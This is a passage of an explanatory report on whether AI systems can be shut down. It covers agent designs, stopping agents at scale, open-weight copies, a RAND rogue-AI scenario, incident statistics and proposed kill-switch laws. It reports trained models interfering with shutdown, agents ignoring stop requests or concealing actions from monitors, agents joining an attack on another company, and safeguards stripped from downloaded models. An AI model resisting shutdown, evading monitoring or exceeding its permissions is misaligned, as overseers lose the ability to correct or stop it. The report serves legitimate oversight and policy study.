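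Thorstad is therefore right that equal-length preferences have a drawback that the published usefulness scores don't measure, but one example doesn't show that safe designs generally carry a high safety tax. The size of the tax matters because, as Goldstein and Robinson note, a high one gives companies a reason to build systems without the protection. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only during development and then deploying systems with other goals. That would avoid the tax, but the deployed systems would lack the tripwire.

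| Design | Main assumption | Guarantee | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The compensation is exact | No reason to cause or prevent a press, but none to maintain the button | Theory | Little lost work, weak protection |
| Equal-length preferences | Resisting shutdown is costly | The agent never pays to change when it stops | Proofs; trained language models still interfered 23 to 30% of the time | Turns down useful extra time; may prepare for unlikely long runs |
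| Shutdown-seeking | Good work is the easiest route to shutdown | Only an informal theorem with strong conditions | Hypothetical cases | May misbehave or quit early |
| Corrigibility transformation | The agent really adopts the new goal, and blocking requests costs something | Accepts approved requests with no earlier loss of performance | Proofs, two simple games and a test of instructions | No built-in reason to prepare for a stop |
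| Ranked safety values | Developers can measure each value accurately | Waits for people, keeps the switch usable and tells the truth | Proofs | People's time, and sometimes worse decisions |
| Written rules | Training turns the rules into reliable behaviour | None | Compliance varies widely, even among one developer's models | Not measured separately |

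## Does shutdown still work when AI runs at much larger scale?

Most work on designing agents that accept shutdown, and on testing whether they do, deals with one agent at a time. Companies now run agents by the hundred or thousand, often on models that many other companies have downloaded or come to rely on. That makes stopping them harder in four ways. With more agents, at least one is more likely to ignore a request to stop. A fault does more damage before anybody reacts. Copies of the model end up on machines the developer can't reach. And the people in charge lose more by stopping. Ordinary confusion is enough to cause the first problem, and the other three would arise even if every agent obeyed.

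### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of Ledger, the imaginary office system, and each copy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of ignoring a stop request. The chance that they all stop is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the number of agents rises.

| Agents | Each ignores 1 request in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
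|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 90% |

All seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench failed to stop more often than one time in 1,000. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 1,000 copies, the company would need agents that ignore no more than about one request in 100,000. It would need roughly 300,000 successful tests in a row to have good evidence of a rate that low.

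Repeating the shutdown request may help. If an agent that ignored the first request is no more likely than the others to ignore the second, two requests raise the chance of a complete stop to 99.9 percent. But an agent that ignored the first because it thought it was forged will probably think the second is forged too.

The 37 percent also assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of one model with the same instructions may not. If all 1,000 copies respond identically, they all stop 99.9 percent of the time and all keep running the other 0.1 percent. The average number left running is one in both cases, but with independent failures the company will often have one, two or three agents to deal with, instead of very rarely having all 1,000. Agents in contact can also influence one another, and could pass on reasons to keep running as easily as reasons to stop. The research nonprofit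 METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company over several days.

An enforced stop at the host, the computer that runs the agents, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on 1,000 separate decisions. If the copies run on 20 hosts and the command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each, it works on all 20 about 98 percent of the time. Staff can then see which host is still running and try again. A company that runs many agents on its own machines therefore has a strong reason not to rely on cooperative stops, but the number of agents doesn't imply that they can't be stopped.

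A company needs to know where all its AI agents are to shut them down. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

### Damage per minute

The damage from a fault is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time people take to notice the fault, decide what to do and act. A thousand Ledgers that each send one wrong payment a minute will send 30,000 in the half-hour that OpenAI allows its responders to rule out a false alarm. If stopping them then takes 35 seconds, as it can with OpenAI's Control Room, they will send fewer than 600 more, so at this scale a faster decision could prevent many more wrong payments than a faster switch.

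Delay is even worse if the fault spreads. Suppose a faulty agent can start others like itself, and their number doubles every ten minutes. One agent would become eight in half an hour and 32,768 in two and a half hours, which is about how long OpenAI's staff took to stop a misbehaving research run in September 2026.

The remedy is to let software order the stop, since software can also react quickly. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July attack. But OpenAI already knew the details of that attack when it designed the monitoring, so this is weaker evidence of how it would handle the next one. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic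 has since fixed.

Automatic stops also bring false alarms, which become more frequent as the number of agents grows. If the monitoring raises one false alarm in every 10,000 hours of an agent's work, a company with one agent running day and night will have less than one a year on average, while a company with 1,000 such agents will have one every ten hours. The company could probably tolerate these if each alarm paused only the agent concerned, but if each stopped the whole system, staff would soon be tempted to switch off the monitoring.

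### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can shut down its own service, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use open-weight models from China, and the two Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November. They compare the models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Radio equipment stays where it is installed, whereas a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from. The chairmen write that tracing these adapted models is far harder than finding equipment, and that replacing them can take months.

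Their examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built a coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A programmer using Composer 2 would have had no reason to think of it as a copy of Kimi, and Moonshot could not turn it off.

Nobody knows how many such copies there are. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of its American traffic. The share for the whole country could be much lower, because OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users. But the figure also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which is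 the use that is hardest to stop from outside. Price is a large part of open-weight models' appeal, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

Downloaded models can also lose their safeguards. The House chairmen say that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove them from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer. An American developer had found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Similar retraining could presumably remove a model's tendency to stop when told. A design that makes an agent accept shutdown therefore protects people only from copies whose owners have not altered it.

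Uren finds the chairmen "a bit handwavy" about the risks, since any AI system could have flaws that ordinary tests miss. The chairmen are also more concerned about dependence on China than about shutdown. For shutdown, who runs a model matters more than where it comes from. Airbnb can stop its own copies of a Chinese model without asking anyone, and may have more control over them than over a model that an American developer hosts. Cursor has told the committees it will look into phasing out its Chinese models, which suggests that an identifiable company can replace them if it wants to.

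Shutdown is harder when people don't want to stop, or when companies don't know which models they are running. Better records would help those companies. DoorDash, for example, checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the file. A hash can confirm that a file is an exact copy of a known model, but it won't identify a version that somebody has retrained. If someone refuses to stop, such as a criminal with a private copy, the authorities can shut the model down only through that person's own machines and connections, which they have to find first.

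### When stopping costs too much

Suppose Ledger's owners suspect a fault that, if real, would cost $10 million, and stopping Ledger now would prevent the whole loss. While Ledger is a small trial, stopping it costs $100,000, so stopping makes sense if the chance of a real fault is more than 1 percent. Once Ledger pays every supplier and the company has no other way to pay them, stopping costs $4 million, and the owners would want to be more than 40 percent sure. With the same fault and the same switch, they will wait for much more evidence, and the damage continues while they wait.

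The closest thing to a public test of such dependence came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers lost access with no date for its return. They had "no warning or transition period", according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. Anthropic apologized for the disruption. Within two days, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, had written to the government asking for the models back, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

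The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable the next day (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). The protests may have contributed, but they are not the official explanation. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to align Fable with American interests.

This was a mild test of dependence. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations only that month, so few can have rebuilt much of their business around it. Customers could also use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order would not affect. The suspension worked and lasted nearly three weeks. Yet the two new models had determined defenders by the first weekend, even with a substitute available. An order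 to withdraw every model that a hospital or a tax office uses would surely meet much stronger human resistance.

Cutting off one service can also drive its users to alternatives that are harder to control. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that a blunt restriction can push people towards less transparent workarounds. CEPA concludes that allied governments will remember how suddenly they could lose access to American AI. Some may respond by choosing open-weight models, which no foreign government can withdraw.

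Many companies have not prepared to shut down AI agents or to keep working without them. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent said their organizations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent. The company sells security products, so it benefits from alarming figures, and "no tested way" includes organizations that have a switch but have never tried it. The survey also doesn't show how many could keep working after a shutdown. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks small firms are more exposed because they tend to rely on the same few frontier models and have less money to spread across several.

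Depending on an AI system doesn't always prevent people from shutting it down. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep selling its best models, yet it withdrew them within hours because the law required it. Owners who would hesitate to shut down a system on their own may act quickly under an order, but a government official then has to weigh the same drawbacks.

### If an AI had already spread around the world

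The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, about an AI that was running on computers worldwide and threatened humanity. The scenario assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers and resists attempts to stop it. Vermeer examines three last resorts and finds none of them reliable.

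The most violent way to shut down AI at this scale is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse by a factor of ten, and data centres may be well shielded. Power grids are more vulnerable, but people also depend on them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

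Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but it would not remove any copies. The internet has no central switch. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks like the most feasible option, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep their own records of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic would require the cooperation of large network companies, many of them outside the United States. Cutting physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. People would also have to organize the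 rest of the response without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but it is also the most speculative. A program strong enough to beat the rogue AI might be hard to control, and restricting it tightly might make it lose.

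Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and notes that these would probably be better when people can identify specific targets. The study is therefore not evidence that ordinary shutdown fails. It does show that few options remain once a hostile system has spread beyond known machines, so it is important to stop one before then. Vermeer draws the same conclusion and urges governments to agree on plans in advance, because many countries acting together would have more options than one acting alone.

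### What large data centres make easier

Scale can also make shutdown easier. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, in large buildings that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. A few companies own most of these buildings and run the best models for customers around the world. Millions of users may therefore depend on machines that a handful of people can order shut down, as happened with Fable.

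The arithmetic that makes 1,000 agents hard to stop by request also applies to their owners. If officials have a 99 percent chance of reaching any one owner in time and persuading them to act, their chance of succeeding with every owner is about 97 percent when there are three owners and about 1 in 23,000 when there are 1,000. A million copies of a model under three owners may therefore be easier to stop than 1,000 copies under 1,000 owners.

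An AI that escaped from its developer would also find it hard to replace a large data centre. In Vermeer's scenario, the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many devices while their owners tried to keep it out, whereas the programs used to hunt it could run on entire data centres reserved for them. If ability depends on computing power, this would give the defenders an advantage.

The Indian Express (2026) objects that AI systems run in many data centres worldwide, with backups that preserve their work when one fails. That is a good reason not to rely on cutting the power to a single building, but it matters less if one company controls all the buildings and its staff can give one order to all of them. A more serious objection is that this central control may not last. The House chairmen argue that Chinese open-weight models are no longer safely six months behind American ones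 in cybersecurity. An ability that only a few companies can offer this year may be available for anyone to download next year, and running a model takes much less equipment than training one.

When a small number of owners control the models that many businesses use, stopping those models is physically easier, but the decision can be harder because one stop interrupts all of those businesses at once. Hackers might also take over a kill switch, as The Indian Express notes, and a switch that could stop a model worldwide would be an attractive target.

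### Keeping the switch usable

Preparation can make a shutdown less disruptive. Guccione recommends listing the essential processes that use AI, the provider each process relies on, and the data and systems it connects to. The next step is a fallback for the most important processes. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio suggests avoiding dependence on one provider, but if two providers' products use the same underlying model, shutting down that model would affect both. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

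A fallback doesn't have to do as much as the system it replaces. Suppose Ledger pays 1,000 bills a day and two clerks can pay 100 each by hand. The company can keep going for a while with just the clerks if somebody has already worked out which 200 bills can't wait. If that reduces the cost of stopping Ledger from $4 million to $500,000, the owners can justify stopping it when they think there is a 5 percent chance of a fault, rather than 40 percent. But the clerks have to stay in practice, and a company that brought in Ledger to save on wages will be reluctant to keep paying them.

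Staged stops are another way to reduce the disruption of a shutdown. Goryachev (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that it is working towards "tiered responses", with automatic shutdown reserved for severe problems. He points out that this leaves a private company to choose when a system it built gets switched off. For Ledger, the first stage might be to hold large payments, the second to let it read accounts but not pay anyone, and the third to end its process. Staff will use the first stage more readily than the last because a mistake there does so little harm. But stages suit accidents better than resistance, because a gentle first step could warn a system that is trying to stay on and give it time to prepare. Staff who suspect interference should therefore go straight to an enforced stop.

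Drills can show whether a shutdown plan works at full scale. A test on one copy of Ledger won't reveal that the thousandth copy runs on a computer nobody listed. A company should also practise working without the system, perhaps by having the clerks take over for an afternoon. Governments need practice too. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they most needed to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. Establishing responsibility takes time, so a plan that requires a full explanation before anyone may act is likely to be too slow.

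Companies can write some of these requirements into their contracts. TechTarget advises technology managers to consider how they could intervene when they choose suppliers, rather than wait for a law to require it. A useful contract would name the supplier's night contact and say how quickly the supplier must stop an agent and how much notice it must give before withdrawing a model for other reasons.

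Limits on what agents may do can reduce harm before anybody notices a fault. Suppose the bank accepts no more than 20 payments an hour from Ledger without a person's approval. If Ledger sends one wrong payment a minute for two and a half hours, at most 60 of the 150 go through without approval. The limit has to apply to the company's whole account, since 1,000 copies with a limit of 20 each could still send 20,000 an hour. Because the bank enforces the limit, it holds even if Ledger tries to get round it, unless Ledger can deceive the person who approves the rest. However, legitimate payments will sometimes have to wait, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to raise the limit.

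## Who may order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

Few laws give anyone the power to stop an AI system that is doing harm. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez examined 40 statutes, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Perez also studied past incidents to learn what had stopped harmful systems and what was missing when they weren't stopped.

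### What stopped harmful AI systems

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 cases in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately applied it to the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements, partly by judging cases individually and partly by rules fixed in advance. Excluding the 187 cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

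| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. In 340 of those, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle.

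Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, platforms, courts and government agencies were responsible for the rest. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it produced racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

In 632 cases, a system could have had a stop but did not, and in four out of five of those the missing element was a legal one. For example, American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

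### How far to trust the numbers

The 80 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. Perez also doesn't count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. In one such case in 2016, a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one colliding with a small child.

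The split between legal and technical gaps is much less certain, because the two models' classifications of feasibility matched in only 60 percent of incidents. In 273 cases, one model classified a stop as available and the other as merely possible. Either label fits when an operator could have switched a system off but had no duty to.

The scheme also has a rule that harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, count as legal gaps. Perez tested this rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement, which lowered the legal share from 80 percent to 77 or 68, depending on where those cases went. But this test captures only part of the rule's influence, because both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall to 257 of 632, or 41 percent. The "four out of five" figure therefore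 depends heavily on one decision about how to classify these harms, although reclassifying all 249 cases would go too far, because a duty to take deepfakes down is a legal matter.

For agents, the result is reversed. Where an agentic system had no stop, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in five. Most of the 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so this is weak evidence about systems like Ledger, the imaginary office system. Resistance to being stopped appears in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

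### Four bills in Congress

American news reports use "kill switch" for several bills. The best known is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes some others, and Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers one in the Senate.

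| Bill and sponsors | Who could order a stop | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, House) | The secretary of homeland security | Introduced 23 July, then sent to a subcommittee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Senate) | The companies themselves | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September |
| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan, House) | The commerce secretary, over a company's AI development | Introduced in July |
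| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler, House) | Nobody in government | Announced in September |

John Kennedy asked the Senate to approve a kill-switch proposal by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Rand Paul objected, so there was no vote. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. The House bill was not involved. Feldgoise and colleagues link to a different House proposal, from Representative Tom Kean, which adds to the confusion.

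The Stop Rogue AI Act is about finding AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built it, and revoking its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to follow these standards. The office announced the bill's introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN still listed it as not formally introduced.

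None of these bills was close to passing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that the Senate had no timetable for votes on AI. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

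### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The Act would apply to a company that offers an AI system to others, for example through a hosted service, if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year and the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

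The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. First the secretary would have to determine that at least one of the following had happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
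- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The bill doesn't specify how much evidence the secretary needs. The last trigger is also very broad. Read literally, it could cover a customer-service program that had learned to flatter people for good ratings, though any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

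The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the kind of attack that prompted it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* explains that Congress was responding to the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were taking part in a test. The government could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer testing, but the developer could dispute that while the attack continued.

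Suppose Ledger sends money to the wrong accounts and hides this from its monitoring. The company that uses Ledger is probably too small for the Act to cover, but the developer that hosts the model might be large enough. The secretary could then order the developer to suspend Ledger's account without cutting off other customers.

After an order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance by inspecting the site or auditing the records. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, they would have no direct access to the developer's servers. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

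A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Failure to answer in that time would count as a refusal. The request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

Under the bill, a shutdown order has no expiry date, and there is no test for lifting it. Aviation law handles this better, as Perez shows with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause of two crashes. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs and other changes each aircraft needed before it could fly. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in a similar way, after the company trained a filter to block a method of bypassing the model's safeguards that had worried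 the government. But no statute had set that condition, and the government never published the order that withdrew the model.

### California's veto and its new order

Two years before the bills in Congress, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. Each developer would have had to state in advance when it would carry out a shutdown and consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

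The law that California did adopt, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, relies on reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. However, the law gives that authority no power to stop the model. *The Law of Stop* finds the same gap in New York's version.

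On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order mainly directs state agencies, so a general duty on private developers would probably still need a statute. Independent checks would help because regulators often have to take a company's word that it has complied. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained without proper consent, Everalbum provided a sworn statement as proof of deletion.

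### The European stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires a way to stop high-risk systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring or education. Providers must let a human overseer interrupt these systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. An organization that uses such a system must suspend its use if the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

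This duty depends mainly on how a system is used, not how capable it is. Ledger pays suppliers, which probably isn't a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not require a stop button for it however capable it became. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can also take over the provider's duties while the original developer still runs the model. The legal duty may then fall on the company with less technical power to stop the system.

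The Act does not define a "safe state", though stopping a system the wrong way can be disastrous. In 2013 a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters responding to an engine fire shut down the locomotive, as railway instructions directed. This cut off the air supply to its brakes, and the train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could also leave things worse than they were. No AI law that Perez examined sets out the order in which to stop such a system's parts.

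National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling its use, but no public authority can press the Article 14 stop button itself. Regulators may give the company up to 15 working days to comply, which would be far too slow in a case like Ledger's, with one wrong payment a minute.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. It can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest public power over advanced models in the laws Perez surveyed, but it controls whether a model is on the market and includes no emergency procedure for halting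 agents already at work.

A voluntary code of practice goes further by naming the loss of the ability to shut down a model as a risk that developers must manage, but each developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The reporting rules also fit models poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition of a "serious incident" was written for finished systems. Only one of its four kinds of harm, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

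### Could a government misuse the power?

The Next Web points out that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the administration in office would decide when to use the switch. An administration could threaten a company that had criticized it, or shut down a service its opponents relied on. Both are easier because the fourth trigger is vague and because an order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it. A company that won its appeal after losing three weeks of business could already have suffered most of the damage.

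Courts are a limited check on shutdown orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the government in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the ruling had covered only the first ban.

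Even if the Act were rejected, the government would still have power to act. It used export controls to get Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, without publishing the order or its legal basis. A statute with defined triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court would restrain officials as well as empower them, but only if it also closed off this informal route, which the Act does not do. The Act would protect better against abuse if it defined unintended goals more narrowly and made each order expire unless a court renewed it.

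Kennedy's bill avoids government misuse by leaving the switch with the companies, but those companies lose revenue if they use it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises a related objection to the House bill, that it still relies on private companies to cooperate. Heavy fines would make cooperation more likely, but they wouldn't enable a company to shut down a system it has lost control of.

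### False alarms and forged orders

An official with the power to stop a system may use that power too readily or not at all. Suppose officials receive 100 alarming reports, two of which describe real emergencies. If they recognize 95 percent of real emergencies and mistake 5 percent of false alarms for emergencies, they will order about seven stops, about five of them by mistake. The Act's smaller measures, such as slowing a model or suspending one account, would make such mistakes less harmful.

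People who are allowed to stop a machine may also fail to do so. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. A law can give someone authority over an AI system and still not produce a decision in time, so it should also specify who must decide and how soon.

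The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the Act, arguing that the switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Sabotage is one way this could happen. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or hold it for ransom.

This argument is stronger against some designs than others. Companies that host models can already refuse requests to them, so requiring them to keep that ability would create few new targets. A new channel for government orders would add a target, and a company facing fines of $20 million a day might obey a forged order before checking it. Signed orders and a call back to a known official would reduce that risk.

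Perez proposes two further protections that would help with both false alarms and missed ones. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, so a mistaken shutdown would do less harm. The law would also require a delay before certain actions became irreversible, such as holding a transfer before it settles. After a justified shutdown, people would then have longer to reverse what the agent had already done.

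### Britain, and rivals who do not stop

The critic in Computer Weekly also objects that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach, so the Act would control providers but not crime. That is true, but an order that stopped only providers' own systems would still be useful, because those systems have caused some of the most serious recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

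A related worry is that a country that stops its models will fall behind one that doesn't. This worry applies more to a long pause in development than to an emergency stop. Withdrawing one model for three weeks gives a foreign competitor little lasting advantage, especially if the model's developer can keep working on the fault. Other countries also have powers to stop AI systems. Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended in serious cases, although China wrote those rules mainly to control information. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnam's law lets authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

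Orders are harder to apply across borders. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, but the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a different case. Courts could disagree in the same way about an order to stop an AI service everywhere.

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. Its government rejected a kill switch in September, and in November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Such an agreement could make countries less afraid of being the only one to stop. But an official would still need a power in national law to halt a particular system, and Britain would have to create one.
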